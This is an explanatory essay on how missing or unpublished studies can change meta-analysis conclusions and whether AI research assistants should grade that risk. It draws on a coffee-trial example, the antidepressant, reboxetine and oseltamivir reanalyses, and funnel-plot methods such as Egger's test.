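# Should AI research assistants grade the risk that missing evidence changes a conclusion?

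## Missing evidence and the question for AI research assistants

An AI research assistant searches for studies on a question, reads them and writes an answer or a review based on them. Some evidence will be missing because researchers never publish their findings, publish a study but leave results out, or publish in papers the assistant cannot open. If the missing evidence supports a different conclusion, the assistant can accurately report every paper it read and still be wrong. Whether it should tell its reader how likely that is, and in what form, is an open question.

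Human reviewers have worried about missing evidence for decades, mostly in medicine. Their main tool is the systematic review, which tries to find and appraise all the evidence on a question using a method fixed in advance. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* puts the usual time for such a review at a year or more. It contrasts this with Otto-SR, a 2025 AI system that took two days to reproduce and update a whole issue of reviews from Cochrane, the international organisation that sets much of the method for reviews in health care. At that speed, far more people will get review-like answers, and most will probably have no methodologist to ask what the answer left out.

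### How reviewers combine studies

A trial that compares two groups yields an effect estimate, a number for how much the treatment changed the outcome. It may be a difference (pain scores 8 points lower) or a ratio. The risk ratio is the risk of an event in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. Analysts typically put ratios on a logarithmic scale, where "no difference" becomes zero (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*). Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

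A meta-analysis is a weighted average of the results of several studies. In the commonest simple version, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × 1/SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the estimate from study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The squared standard error is the variance, which is why the method is called inverse-variance pooling. Large studies have small standard errors, so they get more weight. The pooled estimate's standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights.

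Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis*, a set of teaching slides, has an invented example about whether caffeinated coffee causes headaches. The slides give the counts and weights, and the risk ratios can be calculated from the counts.

| Trial | Headaches with caffeine | Headaches with decaf | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amore-Coffea | 2 of 31 | 10 of 34 | 0.22 | 6.6% |
| Deliciozza | 10 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 1.11 | 21.9% |
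| Mama-Kaffa | 12 of 53 | 9 of 61 | 1.53 | 22.2% |
| Morrocona | 3 of 15 | 1 of 17 | 3.40 | 2.9% |
| Norscafe | 19 of 68 | 9 of 64 | 1.99 | 26.4% |
| Oohlahlazza | 4 of 35 | 2 of 37 | 2.11 | 5.1% |
| Piazza-Allerta | 8 of 35 | 6 of 37 | 1.41 | 14.9% |

Pooling all seven trials on the log scale gives a risk ratio of 1.38, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.00. Caffeine may raise the risk of headache, but the interval includes 1. Without Amore-Coffea, a trial of 65 people with less than 7% of the weight, the pooled ratio is 1.58 and the interval is 1.08 to 2.31, which excludes 1. Someone who saw only those six trials would conclude, with apparently decent statistical support, that caffeine causes headaches.

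Nothing in the six-trial interval gives the gap away. A confidence interval covers random error, the scatter that would average out over many repetitions, and Cochrane's handbook for reviewers separates this from bias, which is systematic error. Losing Amore-Coffea hardly even widens the interval on the log scale. (The formula above assumes that all the trials estimate one common effect. Random-effects versions let the true effect differ between trials, which evens out the weights, so a small missing trial can matter more.)

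### How evidence goes missing

Publication bias occurs when whole studies go unpublished because of their results. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023), which presents a structured tool for rating the risk of bias from missing evidence, gives a hypothetical example in which a trial of steroid injections for shoulder pain finds that strength improves but pain and function do not. The investigators never submit a report because they expected better results or think no editor will be interested. Catalog of Bias' *Publication bias* describes a real case, Robert John Simes's 1986 study of two cancer therapies. The survival benefit in the published literature shrank or disappeared when Simes used the fuller data from a trial register, a public database in which researchers record trials, ideally before they start.

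Suppose instead that the shoulder investigators do publish, but omit pain and function, or write only that these did not differ between groups, without giving figures that could be pooled. This is selective non-reporting of results, and it leaves the review with the study but without its inconvenient numbers. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) cites the COMPare project, which checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found no results for 42% of the outcomes specified in advance. That figure includes outcomes left out for innocent reasons. *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials* gives a narrower count. In 155 of 2,486 trials (6%), it was clear from the publications themselves that the researchers had measured and analysed the review's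 main outcome without fully reporting it.

"Non-reporting bias" covers both of these, since in both the evidence is absent on account of what it showed.

AI assistants add considerably to the missing evidence because they fail to find or open studies that have been reported. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Eleven were in American Meteorological Society journals, which are free to read a year after publication. The coding agent Claude Code found none of them because the society's website refused its automated requests. Many older articles in another journal, *Weather*, exist online only as scanned images, so a text search cannot match the phrase inside them. With a university library login, the agents found far more.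 Commercial search tools have similar gaps. Products such as Elicit and Consensus often work only from openly accessible data, according to *Data management in literature reviews*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that literature the agents could not reach contributed nothing to their work.

The reason results are missing largely determines the direction of bias in the remaining evidence. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when their absence has nothing to do with their values, as when the post loses some questionnaires. An analysis of what remains will then often be unbiased, though less precise. In non-reporting bias, as Deeks and colleagues point out, the absence by definition does depend on the values. Studies with statistically significant or "positive" results are more likely to be published, so the published record tends to overstate benefits. It usually understates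 harms, since investigators have reason to withhold results that make a treatment look dangerous. Cochrane's *Bias due to missing results in a synthesis* (2021) reports that, among studies lacking a result for a review's main outcome, reviewers suspected selective non-reporting in 50% when the outcome was a benefit and 63% when it was a harm.

Readers can predict the direction of the bias from missing evidence only if they know which result the investigators wanted. Amore-Coffea found fewer headaches with caffeine, a result that a coffee company would have advertised and a decaf company might have withheld.

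The studies an AI assistant cannot reach may not be missing at random, even though a website's policy on bots has no obvious connection with whether a drug works. Language could be one source of bias. In 1997 Matthias Egger and colleagues found that German-speaking authors were more likely to publish a trial in English if its result was statistically significant, which suggested that someone who read only English would see inflated effects. But later comparisons, summarised by Page and colleagues in their 2020 review, found slightly smaller effects in the English-language trials. Citations could be another source. Researchers cite positive studies more often, and in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology questions, ChatGPT-5 retrieved the articles with the highest median citation count of any tool, 130. It is plausible that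 an assistant that favours much-cited papers also favours positive ones, but this is a conjecture that combines two separate findings.

Even if trials are lost truly at random, the errors would roughly cancel only across many meta-analyses. A reader has one meta-analysis, and if it contains seven trials, losing the wrong one can change the conclusion.

### Known and suspected gaps

A known missing study is documented somewhere, such as in a trial register, but its result is not available. A suspected missing study has no direct record, but reviewers infer that it may exist from circumstances or from an odd pattern in the results they have. Page and colleagues' tool treats "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" separately for this reason. A register entry usually gives the planned number of participants, which allows a rough guess at the weight the study would have had. With suspected studies,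 reviewers have to guess even how many there are. They can partly avoid this problem by including only trials registered before their results were known. They can then count exactly what is missing, but the estimate will be less precise if few such trials exist.

A result may be missing because the investigators never measured the outcome, an instrument failed, or the money ran out, so a documented gap doesn't prove concealment.

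An AI assistant can list the title of a paper that it found but could not open. However, it cannot distinguish a paper that its search missed from a study that nobody published, even if any university librarian could quickly get the missed paper.

Two other problems resemble missing evidence but need different remedies. One is attrition, where participants drop out of a trial. In a depression trial, people who relapse may skip the final interview, which biases the trial's result even if the trial is published in full and every reviewer finds it. The other is the invented citation. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Plus produced 60 distinct citations when asked to find older papers on a heart protein. Twenty-seven were to papers that do not exist, 31 were to real papers but had errors in the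 details, and 2 were correct. A reader can expose an invented citation by looking it up, but has no such check for a study missing from the list.

### When a conclusion counts as changed

"Would the missing evidence change the conclusion?" has at least three meanings, and for the coffee trials the answer depends on which one is meant. We can start with the six-trial result of 1.58 and add Amore-Coffea.

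The effect could change direction, so that a treatment that looked helpful now looks harmful. That doesn't happen here, since 1.38 is still above 1. Even the seven-trial estimate would fall below 1 only if a further trial with the same weight as Norscafe found that caffeine cut headaches by more than 70%.

The confidence interval could come to include zero, or 1 for a ratio. In one case, the lower limit falls from 1.08 to 0.96. This change is a poor guide to what matters, although it is the easiest to compute and many readers treat it as the line between "works" and "doesn't". A lower limit that slips from 1.01 to 0.99 crosses that line even though the evidence has barely changed. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* shows that a significant result can rule out any effect large enough to care about, and that a non-significant one can be conclusive if its whole interval lies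 below that size. Cochrane's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) tells kidney and transplant reviewers not to label results as statistically significant or non-significant.

The effect could also cross a decision threshold, the size of effect at which a reader would act differently. Someone who would give up coffee only if it raised the risk of headache by half has a threshold of 1.5. The six-trial estimate is above that threshold and the seven-trial estimate is below it. This meaning is the closest to what readers need, but thresholds differ between readers, such as a patient with migraines and a health ministry. An assistant often doesn't know the reader's threshold, so it would have to ask or state the one it assumed. It would also have to specify whether the estimate itself must cross the threshold or only the edge of its interval.

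### What an assistant could disclose

The least an assistant can do is report 1.58 and its interval as the finding, without mentioning missing evidence. Or it can add a general caveat that unpublished studies may exist, but this is true of nearly every review, so it doesn't help a reader tell a robust conclusion from a fragile one.

An AI research assistant can list the evidence it knows to be missing. *External Apical Root Resorption with Clear Aligners Versus Fixed Appliances* (2026), a review on damage to tooth roots during orthodontic treatment, listed 22 reports that its authors could not obtain. They later obtained 14 through library loans and letters to the researchers, and kept the other eight on the list. A reader can check such a list and perhaps shorten it. But it contains only the known gaps, and the reader still has to work out whether the eight missing reports matter.

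A missing-evidence grade goes further by stating a level or probability of risk that missing evidence would change a particular conclusion. The grade could use the scale that reviewers already use in ROB-ME ("low", "some concerns" or "high"), though the meaning of those levels would not carry over as easily. ROB-ME's levels describe the risk that a pooled estimate is biased, and a conclusion can stand even when the estimate is badly biased, if the true effect is large enough. The grade also differs from a rating of the certainty of evidence, which is a broader judgement of how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes that rating.

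The most exacting form is a probability, such as a 30% chance that the full evidence would bring the interval to include 1. Unlike a caveat, a probability could later be scored against the evidence that turned up. Bayesian meta-analysis is a partial precedent. It combines the data with a prior distribution (a statement of what the analyst believed beforehand) and can give the probability that an effect passes a chosen threshold. Deeks and colleagues warn that analysts with different priors can get different answers from the same data. This problem is worse for missing evidence, because the prior would have to cover how many unseen studies there are and what they found.

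Should an AI research assistant that has found six coffee trials only name the gaps it knows of, or should it also grade the risk that missing evidence changes the conclusion? A grade would spare readers a judgement that few are equipped to make. But it would also be an estimate about studies the assistant has never read, and readers might trust it more than they should.

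## What happened when missing studies were recovered

Researchers have occasionally obtained unpublished results and redone meta-analyses to include them. These reanalyses are the most direct evidence of how often missing studies change a conclusion. Most concern drugs, because companies must submit their trial results to regulators whether or not they publish them.

### Antidepressants

A company that wants a drug approved in the United States must report all its Phase II and III trials, which test whether the drug works, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA later releases its reviews of those trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner's group, used the reviews as a complete list of trials for 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for each one. The list had 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The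 FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that, in the group's opinion, conveyed a positive result. Someone who read only the journals would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%).

The pooled estimate moved much less than that contrast suggests. Turner's group measured the effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the drug and placebo groups' average improvement divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores among patients). It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a third larger. Antidepressants still beat placebo in the full data, so the conclusion changed only for a reader whose decision threshold lay between 0.31 and 0.41.

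*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives the same data drug by drug. All 12 drugs looked weaker in the FDA's data, by between 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone. Every fluoxetine trial had been published, so its 10% drop came entirely from selective reporting within the articles. Sertraline and bupropion had the largest shares of unpublished trials, 60% and 67%, but neither had the largest drop. An assistant that ranked the drugs' risk of bias only by counting missing trials would have got the order wrong.

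In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journals had faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The effect size was inflated by 0.05 (0.29 in the journals against 0.24 in the FDA data), half as much as for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They point out that this offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies publish those results anyway.

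Inflation also varied widely between drugs, around the average of 0.05. Two of the four drugs had almost none. For vilazodone, the journals published two positive trials and none of the five negative ones, and the effect fell from 0.28 in the journals to 0.16 in the FDA's data.

### Reboxetine

In the late 2000s Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments for the country's health system, began reviewing reboxetine, an antidepressant that many European countries had approved from 1997. The institute asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a complete list of its reboxetine trials but did not get one. It learned from other publications that there had been at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, and it could not see the data for almost two thirds of those patients. In its preliminary report, the institute declined to draw any conclusion about the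 drug. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients, 74% of whose data had been unpublished. In the published trials, reboxetine was significantly better than placebo. Across all the trials, the odds ratio for remission, the main measure, was 1.17, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.51. This ratio is the odds of remission on reboxetine (patients who recover divided by patients who don't) divided by the odds on placebo, so an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference. The published data had overstated the benefit over placebo by 99% to 115%.

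The published trials had shown no significant difference between reboxetine and SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed class of antidepressants. In the full set of trials, reboxetine did worse, with an odds ratio of 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96). The odds of an adverse event on reboxetine were about twice those on placebo, a difference that had not been significant in the published data. Britain's guideline body NICE, relying on published studies, had called reboxetine "superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants". Eyding and colleagues thought this conclusion was no longer justified.

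"Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression" called the drug ineffective. The confidence interval for remission does not support that by itself, since its upper limit of 1.51 leaves room for a worthwhile benefit. Better evidence comes from four trials that each compared reboxetine, an SSRI and placebo. Reboxetine did not beat placebo in those trials, but the SSRIs did, which shows that the trials could detect a drug that worked.

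Even here, some verdicts changed mainly because the extra data narrowed the confidence interval. More patients dropped out because of side effects on reboxetine than on fluoxetine, and this difference became significant in that way, although the published and unpublished trials gave similar results on this outcome. Two teams with all the evidence can also reach different verdicts when a result is close to the threshold for significance. An earlier meta-analysis that used the same set of unpublished SSRI trials found no significant difference in response rates, with a risk ratio of 1.08 in the SSRIs' favour (0.98 to 1.19). Eyding and colleagues got 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) and could not explain the discrepancy.

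### Oseltamivir

Far more money was at stake with the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth, and health agencies in several countries said that it would reduce complications or hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most and perhaps all of these claims to one 2003 meta-analysis of ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA, which knew of the same trials, had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications and made Roche state this on the label. So anyone who read the regulator's documents as well as the journals could have seen part of the problem without any hidden data.

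Doshi and colleagues were updating Cochrane's review of the drug and wanted the clinical study reports, which companies prepare for regulators and which run to hundreds or thousands of pages. Roche publicly promised full reports in December 2009, then supplied about 3,200 pages and refused the rest. A freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency produced tens of thousands more pages.

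The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on 107 clinical study reports for oseltamivir and a related drug, zanamivir. Its formal analysis included 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time to symptom relief by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, with a confidence interval that extended less than one percentage point in either direction. Pneumonia cases fell by one percentage point, but the diagnoses were unverified, and the fall was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. One extra adult vomited for every 22 treated.

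The evidence therefore still supported a benefit for symptoms, but the claim about complications went from established to unsettled. *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), a version of the review limited to that drug, also reported no evidence that it reduced transmission, although the World Health Organization's plan for stopping a new pandemic had assumed that it did. Missing evidence doesn't fully explain why the claim about complications became unsettled, because the trials also had no proper definition of pneumonia, which disclosure could not have fixed.

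Roche rejected the review, calling its methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Official advice changed less than the evidence had. In 2016, Penttinen and Catchpole's *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* described these drugs as generally recommended in Europe for patients in hospital with severe influenza. A 2025 survey, *A comparison of national seasonal influenza treatment guidelines across the Asia Pacific*, still described oseltamivir as a first-line treatment. Guideline panels weigh other evidence too, so the advice may have been right, but an assistant that predicted in 2014 that recommendations would change would mostly have been wrong.

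### Why famous cases are a poor guide

People looked for the hidden reboxetine and oseltamivir data because they already had reason to suspect a problem. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, collected examples for around 50 treatments in 40 medical conditions from sources including journal articles, newspapers and government reports. These examples are good evidence that the problem is widespread, but they can't show how often it occurs, because nobody compiles a matching list of treatments whose unpublished trials agreed with the published ones. An assistant that learned about missing evidence from this literature would greatly overestimate how often it reverses a conclusion.

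Antidepressants look like a bad case of missing evidence, even within psychiatry. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* covered eight antipsychotics and found an effect size of 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones. But the unpublished trials were all of two drugs, and no trials were missing for the other six.

A better way to get a base rate is to choose the meta-analyses before knowing how the unpublished data will change their results. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012) came close to this in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*. They started with drugs that the FDA had approved in 2001 and 2002 and that had unpublished results in the FDA's files. For each drug, they chose one published review by a fixed rule (usually the one with the most trials) and recalculated its meta-analyses with and without the FDA's data. This gave them 41 meta-analyses of benefit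 and one of harm, for nine drugs.

The researchers expected the recovered studies to make the drugs look worse. Of the 41 estimates of benefit, 19 fell, 19 rose and three stayed the same. The median fall was 11% (range 1% to 53%) and the median rise was 13% (range 2% to 166%). Both extremes came from the antipsychotic aripiprazole, whose estimated benefit fell by 53% on one symptom scale and rose by 166% on another. These are percentages of the original estimate, so a small original effect can produce a large percentage change. The one estimate of harm increased.

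Adding the missing studies rarely changed whether a benefit was statistically significant. Of the 41 benefits, 34 were significant beforehand and remained so, and four of the other seven became significant in the drug's favour. The size of a benefit could still change substantially when its significance did not. For the migraine drug eletriptan, the risk ratio for being free of pain at one hour dropped from 7.94 to 4.70 and was significant both times.

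The even split is surprising. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) studied the trials behind this sample, and a commentary on it, *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, notes that the unpublished quarter had mostly unfavourable results. One likely explanation is that a trial can be "unfavourable" because it was too small to reach significance, even if its estimate is at least as good as the pooled average. Hart and colleagues also added many secondary outcomes, which investigators may leave out for lack of space.

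There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 41 estimates. They come from only nine drugs, so they are far from independent. All nine drugs had won approval, so the set excludes the drugs whose full record was worst. Another 15 drugs with unpublished results were left out because no suitable review existed. For the psychiatric and dementia drugs in the set, four of five estimates fell, by 22% to 53%, much as the antidepressant estimates had. The type of drug seems to matter, but five estimates are too few to show how much.

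### The wider set of reanalyses

Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, looked for every project that had tested this on a batch of meta-analyses. They found seven, including Hart's, covering 187 meta-analyses in total. Most of the others examined "grey literature", such as conference abstracts and dissertations, and some measured the effect of removing it instead of adding it. Five projects reported enough to count changes in significance. The table names each by its lead author.

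| Project | Meta-analyses | Change in size | Changes in significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAuley, 2000 | 41, various fields | 14 moved by 10% or more | 3 |
| Egger, 2003 | 60, various fields | 72% moved by less than 5% | 4 |
| Martin, 2005 | 3, schizophrenia drugs | Almost none | 2 |
| Hart, 2012 | 42, new drugs | Median fall 11%, median rise 13% | 4 |
| Golder, 2016 | 20, side effects of drugs | No consistent direction | 4 |

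Published studies tended to show somewhat larger benefits. In McAuley's project, the odds ratios from published trials were 15% more favourable on average than those from grey literature. In Egger's they were 7% more favourable, a difference that could be due to chance, though the figure for obstetrics and gynaecology alone was 34%. These averages give little help with a single meta-analysis, because when Egger removed the grey literature, the change in estimated benefit ranged from a 28% decrease to a 24% increase.

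The last column adds up to 17 changes in 166 meta-analyses, or about 10%. In 13 of the 17, the fuller data made a nonsignificant result significant. In the other four, a significant result lost that status, and one of those results concerned a harm. In Martin's schizophrenia reviews, for example, one pooled risk ratio was 0.69 with or without the grey literature, but including it narrowed the interval from 0.35–1.37 to 0.51–0.94. The missing studies agreed with the published ones, but without them the reviewers had too little data to be sure.

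Schmucker and colleagues conclude that leaving out data from unpublished studies overstates the effect in only a minority of reviews. The main reason for caution, which they also give, is that every project could use only those unpublished studies that somebody managed to find. If the hardest studies to find also have the most unfavorable results, the 10% figure is too low. Conference abstracts are fairly easy to find, and in McAuley's project they gave nearly the same results as full articles.

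### Outside drug trials

Social scientists have no equivalent of the FDA's files, but some have found complete lists of studies elsewhere. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments accepted by one US research programme (*Publication bias in the social sciences*, 2014). Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results (no clear effect), and 60 points more likely to be written up. About two thirds of the null results were never written up, so most of the loss happened before any editor saw a manuscript and left no paper for a search tool to find.

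*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before the researchers have results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary articles and 44% of 71 registered reports. Unpublished studies may not explain the whole gap, since researchers writing ordinary articles can also try several analyses and report the one that worked, and researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports. Still, the 96% figure probably overstates how often psychologists find support for their hypotheses.

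Economics may be different. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) checked 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had public results, and 64% of those were null. The paper found little sign that null results were more likely to be missing. An assistant summarising this literature would lack more than half the planned results, but it would have no good reason to assume that the missing ones lean one way.

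None of these studies recalculated a meta-analysis, so they can't say how often the missing results would have changed one.

### How many trials never report

The US FDA announced in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the federal reporting law had no results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results in March. The FDA's figure doesn't account for journal articles, so some of those trials may have had results published there. Bruckner (2023) describes a study that searched both the register and journals for results from a random sample of 400 US trials and found none for 39% of them more than three years after they ended.

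Figures for late reporting are higher and easy to misread, because they include many trials that eventually report. *Toward the publication of every clinical trial* (Drug Discovery News) cites a January 2025 estimate that 76.8% of trials miss the 12-month deadline. In Europe, *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) puts the share that posted results on time at 48%. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) says the agency began to tighten its procedures after 20 health groups complained. Reporting is much better for some groups of studies. For example, *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies published the vast majority of results from studies the FDA had asked for when it approved their drugs.

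For a drug question, a reasonable guess is that about a third of completed trials have no public results. That doesn't mean the conclusion has a one-in-three chance of changing. In Hart's set, unpublished data made up more than half of the evidence in 14 meta-analyses, and the median change in those was 19%, compared with 7% in the rest. All the significant results stayed significant.

### A base rate to start from

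Recovered studies give an assistant some basis for estimating how much missing evidence would change the size of an effect. In a typical medical meta-analysis, adding the missing studies would probably change the estimate by around 10% or less, but changes of 20% or more are common enough to take seriously. The assistant should not assume that the estimate will fall, except perhaps for new psychiatric drugs, where recovered data have mostly lowered it.

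The crude rate of change in statistical significance is one in ten, but this combines results that lost significance with results that gained it. None of the 34 significant benefits in Hart's set lost significance. These cases are not independent, but even if they were, a true rate of up to about 8% could plausibly produce that result. About 5% seems a defensible starting estimate for the risk that a significant benefit loses significance, with a higher figure for a non-significant result that might become significant with more data. Either estimate should be higher if the confidence interval ends close to the line of no effect, or if data are missing for most of the patients known to have been studied, as with reboxetine.

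There is no base rate for how often recovered studies change a recommendation, so any percentage would be made up. Schmucker and colleagues had planned to count changes in clinical relevance, but the projects they found reported changes in effect size and statistical significance. The remaining evidence is individual cases, and the two best known had different outcomes. Reboxetine's full data undercut the wording of a national guideline, while oseltamivir kept its place in several guidelines.

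All these figures also come from projects in which human reviewers had searched the published literature competently. They had mostly found the journal articles and lacked only material outside them. An AI assistant that cannot open a publisher's website is also missing some journal articles, and no one has measured how often that changes a conclusion.

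## Funnel plots and the dispute over what they show

The recovered studies give an assistant some base rates, but on a new question it usually has only the studies it found. Human reviewers in that position often draw a funnel plot, a scatter plot with one dot for each study in a meta-analysis. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual layout. The horizontal axis is the effect estimate, and the vertical axis is the standard error, reversed so that the largest studies are at the top. Estimates from small studies vary more by chance, so the dots spread out towards the bottom and form an upside-down funnel. Two sloping lines mark 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pooled estimate. If there is no bias and every study estimates the same true effect, about 95% of the dots fall between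 the lines.

Missing studies can leave a gap in the funnel. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.3 and journals publish only statistically significant results. To be published, a large study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an estimate above about 0.2, which it will get about 85% of the time. A small study with a standard error of 0.4 needs an estimate above 0.78, more than two and a half times the true effect, and only about one in nine will get it. The journals would therefore contain most of the large studies but only the small ones that greatly overestimated the effect, and the lower left of the plot would be nearly empty. Richard Light and David Pillemer, who proposed the plot in 1984, called this "a bite out of the funnel".

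### Egger's test

Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, replaced the visual impression with a regression. The analyst divides each study's effect (on the log scale, for a ratio) by its standard error and fits a straight line:

Yᵢ/SEᵢ = a + b × (1/SEᵢ)

The test is whether the intercept, a, is zero. Multiplying both sides by the standard error shows why: Yᵢ = b + a × SEᵢ. Here b is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero, and a is how fast the estimates move away from b as studies get smaller. If small and large studies agree on average, a is zero. If a is 1, studies with a standard error of 0.4 give estimates 0.4 higher than b on average. For outcomes such as death, where a benefit makes the log odds ratio negative, a negative intercept means small studies show more benefit.

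We can try this on the coffee trials, leaving out Amore-Coffea as before. The intercept is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.74 (p = 0.33), so the test doesn't detect the loss of a trial that changed the result. There is some sign of the loss in the plot, because the two least precise trials, Morrocona and Oohlahlazza, both lie to the right of the pooled estimate, and the lower left, where Amore-Coffea would be, is empty. But two small trials would both land on the right a quarter of the time by chance.

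Egger and colleagues checked their test against eight meta-analyses, each followed by a single large trial of the same treatment. Four of the meta-analyses agreed with the large trial, and four had overestimated the benefit. The test found asymmetry in three of the four that overestimated and in none of the four that agreed. The one it missed, on aspirin for pre-eclampsia, had only six trials, and it became clearly asymmetric after the researchers added nine later ones. These results are encouraging, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.14).

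They then applied the test to 75 other meta-analyses and found asymmetry in 38% of those from leading medical journals and 13% of those from Cochrane. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as asymmetry, a lenient threshold they chose because the test has little power with few trials. At that threshold, the test should flag about 10% of meta-analyses in which small and large studies agree, so the Cochrane figure is close to what chance alone would produce. They also ran each regression with and without weights and kept the version with the larger intercept, which makes false alarms more likely.

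### What contours add

In 2008 Jaime Peters and colleagues proposed the contour-enhanced funnel plot. It is centred on zero instead of the pooled estimate, and shading marks where a study would be significant at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels. The edge of the 5% region is where the effect equals 1.96 standard errors. The metafor package for the statistics program R draws the plot this way.

The shading helps because the likely cause of a gap depends on where it falls. If studies seem to be missing from the non-significant area, the gap is consistent with researchers or journals having dropped null results. If they seem to be missing from the significant area, or from the direction the investigators would have liked, Sterne and colleagues think something other than reporting bias is probably responsible.

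That inference depends on why studies go missing. The missing trial, Amore-Coffea, is significant (p = 0.04), and none of the six remaining coffee trials is significant alone. The gap is therefore in the significant area, which would usually suggest a cause other than reporting bias. That reading would be wrong if a decaf company had buried the trial. It would also mislead an AI assistant that had failed to open the paper, because websites block automated requests regardless of a trial's p-value.

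### Other causes of asymmetry

Treatments can really work better in small studies. Early trials often recruit high-risk patients, who have more to gain, and a small team may deliver a demanding treatment more carefully than many hospitals can. Egger's test had flagged a meta-analysis of specialist consultations for elderly hospital patients. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), who had written the meta-analysis, responded in a letter the following year that the asymmetry reflected true differences between the trials. Egger and colleagues had themselves suggested that the larger trials might have implemented the consultations less thoroughly.

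Mixing different kinds of study can produce the same picture. *The case of the misleading funnel plot* (Lau, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2006) describes a meta-analysis of inhaled cromoglicate for children with asthma in which the reviewers saw a gap in the plot and concluded there was publication bias. The plot gave a different impression when Lau and colleagues grouped the trials by the children's age and by study design.

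Small studies also tend to have poorer methods, which tend to inflate effects. This may partly explain the conflicting results for intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. A meta-analysis of small trials found that it reduced deaths, and then ISIS-4, a trial with 58,050 patients, found no benefit. The funnel plot is strikingly asymmetric, but many of the small trials that favoured magnesium were not significant, so selection for significant results can't fully explain the asymmetry. Sterne and colleagues suspect weak methods, or improvements in routine care that left magnesium with less to add. Egger and colleagues had considered the second explanation in 1997 and thought the trial data did not support it. A later trial, MAGIC, gave magnesium on top of modern treatments and again found no benefit (odds ratio 1.0, interval 0.8 to 1.1). But this result would be expected whether better routine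 care had removed magnesium's benefit or magnesium had never worked.

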